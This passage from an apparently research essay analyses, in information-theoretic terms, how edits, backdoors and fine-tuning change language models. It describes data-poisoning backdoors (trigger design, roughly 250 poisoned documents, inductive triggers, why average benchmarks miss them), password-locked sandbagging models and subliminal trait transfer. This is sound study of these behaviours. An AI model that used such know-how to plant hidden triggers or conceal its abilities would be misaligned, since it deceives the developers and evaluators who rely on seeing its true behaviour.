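The unedited model answered 15.5% of the unrelated questions correctly, so AlphaEdit, at 8.0%, lost about half of that accuracy. SCR lost none, and it beat the methods that change weights in every comparison. Its main disadvantage is that searching the stored facts and reading a longer prompt take time with every question, whereas a weight edit adds no delay.

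Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the damage. A network's internal vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, where even a small edit can exceed the normal variation. In their measurements, a single edit often did so in many directions. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, since a change that is large relative to the normal variation need not affect the output.

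Standard tests may also miss some of the damage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Local Edits* that these tests cover only a limited set of related facts. They found further drift when they slightly changed the vectors that represent the input. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) again finds a large gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning with facts that depend on it.

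An edit could make the reasoning model produce the right next word, but when the model reasoned at length, it often went back to the outdated fact and sometimes invented an explanation to reconcile it with the new one. We would expect this if the edit added only one strong link and left the old fact and its connections in the network.

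## What does a compact backdoor add to the network?

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase that ordinary users never type. It is similar to a factual edit, which changes the answer whenever a particular name comes up, but a backdoor can affect anything the network does. Someone who tampers with a model's training data could plant one, and researchers plant harmless ones to learn how they work.

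A backdoor consists of a trigger, a triggered behavior, and a conditional link that produces the behavior only when the trigger is present. The base network may already have some of these parts and lack others, so it is better to consider each part separately than to classify the backdoor as a whole. For example, a model might answer in German whenever the prompt contains a certain sequence of ten random tokens.

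### The trigger

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, specifying one takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and specifying ten takes about 156. Shannon's source coding theorem, which Donoway and colleagues cite, implies that no code does better on average, because the average message can't be shorter than the entropy of its source, here about 156 bits. Some triggers may have shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in 500 can have one at least ten bits shorter.

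The base weights contain no information about which tokens were drawn at random for an arbitrary trigger, so the backdoor has to add that information as payload. A meaningful trigger can take far fewer bits. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used the first name Michael as the trigger in several experiments, and picking one name from a list of 4,096 takes 12 bits.

The network may also learn less than the full trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, one to switch the output from English to French and the other to switch it to German. The trigger for French is three Latin words, or nine tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tried the words in every order on the 8-billion-parameter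 model. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across the words mostly destroyed the effect. Specifying the order of three words takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, and the network's response mostly did not depend on those bits.

### The triggered behavior

If a network already knows German, a backdoor that makes it answer in German only has to select that ability. By the index argument, selecting one of 100 languages takes fewer than 7 bits. A backdoor needs more bits when the behavior depends on information the network doesn't have. If the trigger made the model recite 100 particular random digits, the change would have to encode the digits too, which would take another 332 bits.

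Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, together with 100,000 lists that it had written for other users without the instruction. No training example contained a German word, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model German. Afterwards, the model answered ordinary questions in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. The number lists must have carried some statistical trace of the instruction, enough to point the model to a language it already knew.

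They got a similar result with 208 bird names that have gone out of use since 1838. When the training data paired these names with Michael and current bird names with other users, the model answered 72% of Michael's general questions as if it were living in the 19th century. A list of bird names contains very little about the 19th century, so most of the persona must have come from pretraining.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for this kind of reuse in three Gaperon models. They ranked the attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer, by how much they contributed to the trigger's effect, and again by how much they contributed when the model simply continued a text in French or German. The two top tens shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost none. This overlap shows that the backdoor and ordinary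 language share components. It doesn't show which came first, because the developers planted the triggers during pretraining and there is no earlier version of the network to compare.

The German trigger raises the question of how well a network must have learned a behavior before a trigger can activate it. Kulumba and colleagues got inconsistent results with this trigger and suspect that the model was trained on too little German, which they estimate at less than 1% of its training tokens. But according to *Gaperon*, both triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. The problem may be in Kulumba and colleagues' measurements, since the model had evidently learned enough German to switch to it.

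### The conditional link

The change that adds a backdoor to a network may not need to contain a condition. If it does contain one, the condition could be a match with a key, as in a rank-one factual edit.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They froze its weights and trained only a single vector, which they added to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still chose correctly in nearly all new examples of the same kind.

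Attention can explain how a constant addition has a conditional effect. The last position produces a query vector q, each earlier position j produces a key vector k_j, and the product q · k_j determines how much the last position copies from position j. If W_Q is the matrix that produces the query, adding a vector s changes that product by

(W_Q s) · k_j,

ignoring the rescaling between layers. W_Q s is the same for every prompt, but the keys are not. If the trigger's key matches it well, the last position starts copying from the trigger, and without the trigger there is nothing similar to copy from. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied information happens to point toward risk. When they restored the original queries in the later layers, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation, although they call the evidence preliminary.

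In that case, the base network already had the mechanism for checking the condition, and the vector only had to specify the trigger. That information was new, so the vector's entries had to contain it.

The link in Gaperon looks more elaborate. Kulumba and colleagues traced it through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads each contribute a little to assembling the trigger at the last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to distinguish French from English labels as English. The MLP in the last layer turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Replacing the vector at the last position in any layer removed nearly the whole effect. The middle stage looks like something the network built for the trigger, while the last stage also handles ordinary French. (In the layers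 where the signal is best hidden, ordinary French has no stable direction either, so the hidden form is less clearly separate than it sounds.)

A backdoor can thus construct a new trigger condition while selecting a behavior the network already has. In the example with ten random tokens, about 156 of the roughly 163 bits specify when to speak German. The other seven specify German as the language, and none are needed for its grammar or vocabulary.

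Training data has to convey the "only when" part of the condition as well as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that the 5,000 lists for Michael had no effect by themselves. Training on them for as many steps as the full mixture made no difference, and using twenty times as many such lists produced at most 4% German answers. They explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, suppose the tendency to use German is

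a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael).

Every poisoned example has both features, so these examples determine only the sum of the task's weight a and Michael's weight b. A preference for small weights then assigns most of the effect to the task, so we wouldn't expect the model to answer other kinds of questions in German. The clean examples have the task without Michael and without any German. They push a toward zero, so b must account for the German in the poisoned examples. The same thing happened in a small image classifier. After 9,000 correctly labeled digits were added, a white patch made the classifier label 60.5% of other digits as "7", up from 9.8%. So part of the information about a backdoor can be in examples that look harmless.

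### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on how much data a backdoor needs, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each with a trigger followed by random tokens. They intended each model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

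Training on 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor at every model size tested, but 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, for the 600-million-parameter model. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, the larger model should have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smaller one.

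Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have canceled out the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and 250 documents were still enough. Fine-tuning gave similar results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. They summarize the results with a fitted formula,

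success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned ones for the same success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

We would expect this pattern if the poisoned documents convey a message of fixed length. The instruction "after this trigger, write gibberish" is equally long whether the rest of the data has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The rest of the data also does little to contradict that instruction, because the trigger doesn't occur there.

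But the number of documents mainly reflects how many training steps the network needs to learn the link between the trigger and the behavior, not the length of the message. The random tokens in 250 documents contain nearly 3 million bits, almost all of which the network can ignore, since any gibberish will do. The number also depends on how the training is done. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90, even though the trigger and the behavior stayed the same length.

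Gibberish is also easy to specify, for the reason given earlier about changes that break a model. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the absolute number of poisoned documents for switching languages and for complying with harmful requests, but a language model can already do these things too. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors that affect how a model acts as an agent, varying both the number of poisoned documents and model size. Its experiments at low poisoning rates used only one run per setting, so they can't locate a threshold precisely.

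### Triggers that never appear in training

In an inductive backdoor, the trigger never appears in the training data, and the network infers it from a pattern. Suppose the examples connect a behavior to prompts that mention 1850, 1862 or 1871. A network that generalizes to "the 19th century" will also respond to 1889. If it already represents 1,000 such categories and treats them as equally likely, specifying this one takes about 10 bits. The condition, like the behavior, is then a pointer to something the network already represents, and training adds only the link between them.

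This makes searching the training data for the trigger useless. It also means that a trigger's length can be a poor guide to the length of the condition. For example, a rule that takes very few bits may cover a date of ten random-looking digits.

The evidence that networks generalize triggers in this way is mixed. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at small tasks, under a prompt that asked it only to satisfy the grading script, mixed with normal answers under a normal prompt. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions in 15.7% of cases under the cheating prompt, compared with 6.7% when they trained it on the cheating examples alone. A similar prompt absent from training produced part of the increase. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who optimized training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts that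 the text never contained.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an eight-token reference to a numbered section of a technical standard. Tests of 42 variants in ten categories showed that the model had learned a narrower condition than the researchers had predicted. They expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, any technical authority followed by a section number, because this would take less room in a small adapter than the exact sequence. Training therefore doesn't necessarily find the condition with the shortest description, at least as a person would describe it.

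*Lilith* (2026) points out that most reported success rates mainly measure how a model responds to the exact trigger used in training, so they don't settle whether it would respond to other triggers. Tolerating a small change to a known trigger is also different from responding to one the model has never seen.

### Why averages understate a backdoor

Donoway and colleagues describe a toy model that explains why a backdoor can be drastic and still barely affect a model's average performance. They divide all inputs into groups that don't overlap. If a group makes up a share π of the inputs, and the network learns a rule that saves Δ bits per example in that group, the average saving over all inputs is

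π × Δ.

Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and learning the backdoor shortens the encoding of the triggered response by 1,000 bits. The average reduction is 0.001 bits per prompt. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the testers know the trigger and put it in half of their prompts, the average reduction rises to 500 bits per prompt, although the network is the same.

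Excess description length, the measure Donoway and colleagues propose for what a model learns from its training data, has this property because it compares training with performance on a chosen set of test inputs. Conditional description length lacks it because the message has to specify the backdoor however rarely it fires. A rarer trigger usually takes more bits to specify, even though it makes the backdoor's average effect smaller. If the inputs divide into groups that each make up a share π, picking out one group takes log₂(1/π) bits, or about 20 bits when π is one in a million.

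Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in Pythia-6.9B and compared the poisoned model's scores on eight common tests with the original's. As expected, no score changed by more than one percentage point.

### Abilities behind a password

The same construction can hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The learned behavior is to perform like a weaker model when the password is absent, and the password restores normal performance.

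A behavioral change may have a short description that is impossible to find by trial and error. For example, a password of ten random tokens takes 156 bits to specify, while the ability it unlocks may depend on gigabytes of weights. Someone with the password can use the ability immediately, but anyone else would have to search through about 10^47 possible passwords, which would take around 10^27 years at a trillion per second.

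*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a model trained to answer correctly with a password and incorrectly without it. Writing the first part of the model's response for it partly recovers the hidden ability, without the password or further training. The paper also uses a version trained further to make the network's internal vectors differ when the password is absent, which is meant to make the lock harder to bypass.

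Fine-tuning often removes the lock altogether. In the 2024 experiments, a few good demonstrations were often enough, even when they came from a narrower domain than the abilities they unlocked. Reinforcement learning often worked too if someone could judge the answers, though less reliably. The demonstrations contained neither the password nor most of what the model could do afterwards, so they must have selected abilities it already had. For the same reason, limited-parameter fine-tuning is worth trying as a detector of hidden behaviors. According to the 2024 work, however, a lock that researchers add on purpose may be easier to remove than whatever keeps an ordinary model from showing an ability.

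## Can a short description build something the network did not have?

A change that can be described in 208 bits can't have added a large amount of arbitrary information to the network. The network may already have had the ability, and the message may only have selected it. But a short program can also build complicated structure if it runs for long enough, so the length of the message isn't enough to show that the ability was already there.

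### What 208 bits can't hold

Suppose a network has to learn a table that pairs each of 1,000 words with a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Each entry takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.966 bits, so the whole table takes about 9,966 bits. A 208-bit update has room for about 20 entries, and the network can only match the others by chance. Pretraining doesn't help, because the base contains no information about a table drawn afterwards.

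A sender who doesn't care which entries are right can do somewhat better. The decoder can produce 2^208 different tables. Each matches the real table in one entry on average, but the best may match it in about 48. The receiver can't tell which ones. For any decoder fixed before the table is drawn, the chance of getting more than 50 entries right is below one in 30,000.

In practice, training stores much less than the available digits could hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by making adapters memorize sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the adapted model can encode a training sequence in 300 bits, the adapter has stored the other 404. They added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped growing. The table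 shows results for a language model with 2.2 million parameters.

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA of rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA of rank 5, MLPs only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA of rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA of rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number. These figures are lower bounds, since they were still rising slowly when training ended. Each number took up 32 bits, so training used at most about a tenth of the space. At 2 bits per number, the table of 1,000 words would need about 5,000 trained numbers. Thirteen numbers would hold two to four entries, if the same rate applies to such a small update.

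The older figure for whole models is similar. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of made-up people and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The rate varies between studies. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of transformers.

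Pretraining does not seem to let an adapter store more arbitrary content. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained network and to one with random weights. At first the adapter stored much less on the random network, 0.71 bits per parameter compared with 2.80 on the pretrained one. But the random network's outputs were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Once the researchers also trained one number that scaled the outputs, the adapter stored slightly more on the random network, 3.23 bits per parameter compared with 2.96. The pretrained network may have been at a disadvantage because its training on ordinary text led it to assign random text too low a probability.

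A short description can't contain a large amount of arbitrary content, but much useful content isn't arbitrary and can be generated from a short rule. For example, the products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 1,000 take about 20 million bits to write out, but one line of code generates them all.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with random weights, gave the program the rules, and had it play against itself:

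1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A search explores 800 continuations guided by those outputs, and produces better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program picks a move accordingly and continues until the game ends, when the rules determine the result.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities toward those of the search, and its estimate toward the actual result.

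After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Training lasted nine hours, during which 5,000 specialized chips generated 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. It had also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself.

The finished network has a short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the network has tens of millions of parameters, but the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and a short program can carry out the training. A receiver with an ordinary computer could use the rules, the program and a random seed to produce a network that plays equally well. The results of 44 million games could carry up to 70 million bits, but the sender can leave them out because the receiver can replay the games.

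AlphaZero began as a network with random weights, which can't play chess, so there was no existing ability to select. Its ability came from computation during training, so a short description is compatible with building a new behavior. One could still call the description a pointer, because the decoder includes the training program and can produce the finished network, but every short description is a pointer in that sense. Selection is the narrower claim that the base network already had the behavior before training.

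### Measures that count computation

Description length ignores how long the receiver has to compute. Charles Bennett proposed logical depth to make up for this. According to his essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object is deep if producing it from a nearly shortest description takes a lot of computation. The exact definition has two numbers:

An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary.

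A string of coin tosses is shallow because a program that prints it is fast and can't be made much shorter. A million repetitions of 01 are shallow too, because the short program is also fast. AlphaZero's weights look deep. The training recipe is short but takes hours on thousands of chips, and the obvious fast program is many megabytes longer because it contains all the weights. But nobody has ruled out a program that is both short and fast.

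Leonid Levin's measure puts length and time into one number:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length + log₂ of running time) among programs that output x.

Running time adds little to the score because only its logarithm counts. A program of 10,000 bits that runs for 10^24 steps scores about 10,080, whereas 20 million weights at 16 bits each would take 320 million bits. AlphaZero's network is still simple by this measure. Search gives a reason for using the logarithm. Someone who runs all programs side by side, giving each program of length ℓ a share 2^(−ℓ) of the time, will reach the output of a program that needs t steps after about 2^ℓ × t steps. The logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ t.

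A more useful measure here is the length of the shortest program that finishes within a set time limit. If the receiver has a minute, a description of AlphaZero's network probably has to contain most of the weights. If the receiver has nine hours and the training chips, a few kilobytes may be enough. A description length for a trained network should therefore be reported with the amount of computation the receiver must do.

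The essay also defines depth relative to something the receiver already has. An object y is deep relative to x if all nearly shortest programs that turn x into y are slow. For a change to a network, x is the base network and y is the changed one. The 13-number update is quick to apply, and its description, including the formula, is only a few thousand bits long. A slower program could save at most those few thousand bits, so the changed network has little depth relative to the base. A receiver who gets training data instead of the update has to repeat the training, and the result may be deep relative to the base.

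Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. A short training run can still produce a deep network if its input is already deep. The essay illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding one bacterium greatly increases the organized complexity in the flask at once, and the culture adds little more as it grows. A dataset can supply depth in the same way. For example, a network that trained for a few minutes on a file of chess positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves would gain some of the results of nine hours of computation.

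### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Logical depth concerns exact objects, and it doesn't measure how much a neural network could learn from them. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for this purpose. Consider all programs that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P that makes this sum as small as possible:

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode X using P's probabilities.

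The first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can usefully extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner. For coin tosses, the best program gives every outcome the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero. It is also close to zero for noise from a good pseudorandom generator if the learner doesn't know the seed. Under Levin's measure, by contrast, that noise is simple because a short, fast program produces it.

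An experiment with cellular automata shows that you can tell little about the structure a rule generates from the length of the rule. In a row of 64 black or white cells, each cell's color at the next step depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row.

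Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks quickly learned to predict almost perfectly with very little structure. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was, for them, indistinguishable from pure noise. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Each rule can be described in 8 bits, and all three take the same number of steps to run.

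A network can also learn a method that the program behind its data never uses. In another experiment, the program generated a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another, then used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and only part of the table. To predict well, it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols so far, and it learned to do this. The program had the whole table, so it didn't need to estimate anything.

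Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Specifying the order takes only a few bits. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but gave it a higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

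These estimates depend on how one encodes a trained network. One method subtracts the code length of the data under the final network from the length of the prequential code. Finzi and colleagues call this a heuristic, and a more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller, though it ranks datasets similarly. Their definition also allows the learner to start with a pretrained model. In principle, this could measure how much new structure a fine-tuning dataset offers, but they leave that for later work.

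### Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker

Training a language model with a program that checks its answers resembles training AlphaZero. The checker is short, the model produces its own attempts, and most of the resources go to computation. So this kind of training could in principle build new abilities, but it could also just make the model more likely to give answers it already gave sometimes.

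The second effect alone can look like a new ability. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model in 80%, a test with one attempt per problem shows a large difference. But with 200 attempts, the base model has a 98% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98).

Most of the evidence cited in these studies favors this explanation. Tan and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mainly reweights answers the base model can already produce. Morris and colleagues cite a similar finding from another group.

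Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why this would happen. They trained the same kind of adapter on a model with half a billion parameters, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning. Some of the 2,000 training questions asked for a secret code, a random number that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised training gave the model the code, while reinforcement learning only rewarded the model when it happened to guess the code.

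Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none in either case. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. It made 1,536 guesses for each of the two-digit codes that came up most often, but at most ten guesses per code were right, too few to make the code more likely than a random two-digit number.

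On three-digit addition, which the model already got right 77% of the time, both methods reached about 94%. Here reinforcement learning did store information about its particular training examples, about 57 bits compared with 193 for supervised training. When the model often produces the right answer on its own, the reward can reinforce that whole answer.

A secret code is the worst case for learning from rewards, because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. Chess is much easier to learn this way. AlphaZero's search found better moves than its network proposed, so the network could learn from every position, even in a lost game. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. A language model that samples whole answers without a search has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one, and a fixed set of problems may be too hard at first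 and too easy later.

Gradual improvement can still greatly change what a model can do in practice. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, so practice only made success more frequent, but for anyone using the model, going from six in a million to 60% is a new ability.

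The experiments support the selection account when training runs are short and the base model sometimes solves the problems before training. AlphaZero shows that learning from a simple rule for success can go much further with enough computation and a way for the learner to improve on its own attempts. The short-run experiments don't show how far a very long run could take a language model, and the answer may well differ between tasks.

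### New combinations of old operations

Suppose a user prompts a model to take a list of countries, replace each with its capital, remove the vowels, and sort what remains by length. The model may never have done exactly this before. It can already recall capitals, identify vowels and sort, and the prompt supplies the order of the steps.

If a network can perform 1,000 operations, there are 10^15 ways to choose five of them in order, and specifying one such sequence takes about 50 bits. The network can't store every sequence separately, because even the 7.6-billion-parameter network in the 13-number experiments has only about 10^11 bits of weights. The network must instead produce each sequence when it is needed.

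This is hard to classify as either selection or construction. The network already had the operations, which points to selection, but it did not have the function as a whole, which takes only 50 bits to specify. Similarly, a Python interpreter can run a new chess program, but few people would say that the interpreter could already play chess. The program supplies the method, using the interpreter's arithmetic and loops. In the list of capitals, however, the network supplies nearly all the content and the prompt only arranges it.

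A combination can also consist of one operation repeated many times. Finzi and colleagues trained some transformers to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead under rule 54, and others to write out 16 states along the way, so that each prediction covered only four steps. With a small compute budget, direct prediction worked better, and the networks learned increasingly elaborate patterns as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, writing out the states worked better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the network had learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly.

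The 13-number update may have a similar effect if, as Morris and colleagues suggest, it works partly by lengthening solutions. It would then select a habit of writing more and wouldn't have to teach the model any arithmetic. Writing more could let the model finish calculations that it couldn't do in a few lines.

However, a network that has all the parts won't always combine them. Models with edited facts usually failed to produce the conclusions that followed from those facts, even when they had the other facts involved. We therefore can't assume that a model can carry out every combination of its operations, and each kind of combination needs its own test.

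### Short messages can be expensive to find

The 13-number update takes up only 26 bytes, but each training run used 90,000 scored answers. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so they used about 1.9 million scored answers for that size of update.

A shorter message can take more work to find than a longer one. When Cendra and colleagues chose the best of 1,000 random seeds, the result took 10 bits to specify, but scoring every candidate on 200 problems took 200,000 answers. A single run for the 208-bit update needed fewer than half as many. Trying all 2^208 possible settings of its 13 numbers would be impossible, but reinforcement learning uses each score to guide the search, whereas random search uses scores only to rank the candidates.

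Sometimes no method seems to be much better than trying every possibility. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, hid the first h cells of the starting row, and trained a network to predict the result. Someone who knew the hidden cells could supply them in h bits. Without that information, the amount of training needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network had to learn to test all 2^h possibilities.

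A short description can be hard to find even for someone who has the finished object. Bennett's essay calls such objects cryptic. Someone could, for example, add pseudorandom noise to every weight of a network and keep the seed secret. With a 32-bit seed, an investigator who knows the generator and has the original weights could try all 4.3 billion seeds. With a 256-bit seed and a secure generator, the change would still have a description of about 32 bytes, but the investigator would see only gigabytes of apparent noise.

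How hard a change is to find also doesn't show whether it built anything new. A long random password is practically impossible to guess, but it only unlocks an ability the network already has. A false fact about the Space Needle takes no search, since the editor makes it up, and editing it into the network adds a link that wasn't there before.

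## Which tests tell selection from construction?

To tell whether a change selected something the base network already had or built something new, researchers have to vary more than the length of the message. Different groups have swapped the base for another network, given the same data to a different student, counted the bits a model absorbs as it trains, restricted the change to a constant, and compared how easily different networks learn the same behavior. Each of these tests can give a wrong answer, but usually for a different reason, so it helps to use several.

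### Replacing the base

If a change only selects an ability, it should achieve little on a base that lacks the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their search for short programs on a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights. The best program they found scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. On IFEval, the test of following checkable rules, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. (The random network's 26.6% probably comes from rules that nonsense can satisfy, such as using no commas.)

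So pretraining supplied something the programs needed, but not necessarily arithmetic. A network with random weights can't read English, so it would fail at word problems even if it could add and multiply. It can also fail merely because its outputs are badly scaled. In the memorization experiments of Tan and colleagues, an adapter on a random network seemed to store very little until they trained one more number that scaled the outputs. Also, 1.1% is only the best score anyone found. A program of about 14 gigabytes could score as well as the pretrained model by replacing the random weights with the pretrained ones.

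An earlier checkpoint of the same network is a better replacement, because it has some of the language but fewer of the abilities. Gröger and colleagues adapted OLMo-2-7B to 17 tasks at 15 points in its training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, adaptation raised accuracy on three text classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On most other tasks, adaptation began to help much later. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, adaptation gave no improvement at 105 billion tokens. At 449 billion, the unadapted model scored 28%, close to the 26% it would get by always giving the most common answer, but a LoRA adapter brought it to 75%.

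The two checkpoints have the same architecture and received the same fine-tuning data, so the difference must come from the 344 billion tokens of pretraining between them. The result also shows that a base model's score before fine-tuning is a poor measure of its abilities. Anyone who tested only the unadapted model at 449 billion tokens would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

### Changing the receiver

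In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that contain no reference to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it further. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards names the cat as its favorite animal more often. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German worked in a similar way.

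Cloud and colleagues found that the number lists passed the trait only to students that shared the teacher's starting weights. The lists don't describe the trait in a form that other models can use, as an English sentence in praise of cats could influence any model that reads English. They act as a pointer that works only for students with those starting weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about εJd, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The product of that step with the teacher's direction is

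d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The argument doesn't hold for a student that starts from other weights, because its derivatives are different. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but it concerns the direction of a single step, not the size of the effect after a whole training run. It also assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, whereas many experiments, including those of Nief and colleagues, put an instruction in the teacher's prompt.

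The effect can disappear even when the starting weights are the same. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. After training, 1.0% did with a LoRA adapter of rank 2, 50.4% with rank 32 and 10.3% with rank 512. The effect was strongest at rank 64 for eagles and at rank 8 for cats, and it did not appear for dolphins. Full fine-tuning removed the effect.

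The prompt also mattered. The wolf figures come from tests that used the training system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen. Without a system prompt, the share never rose above 13.1%. When the researchers switched the adapter off only at the word "Qwen", the preferences they tested this way mostly vanished. So if a trait fails to reach a student with different starting weights, researchers would need to try several ranks and prompts on both students before attributing the failure to the weights.

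Trying a message in other networks shows whether it encodes its content in a form they can use, but not whether the original receiver already had that content. A LoRA adapter that stores a random table is useless in any other network, because its numbers depend on the weights around them. It is still payload, since nothing in the base contained the table. A pointer can also work in many networks, as a request to answer in German does in every model that knows German. Whether the receiver already had the content is easy to answer for cats, since any large language model can talk about them.

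### Counting the bits a model absorbs

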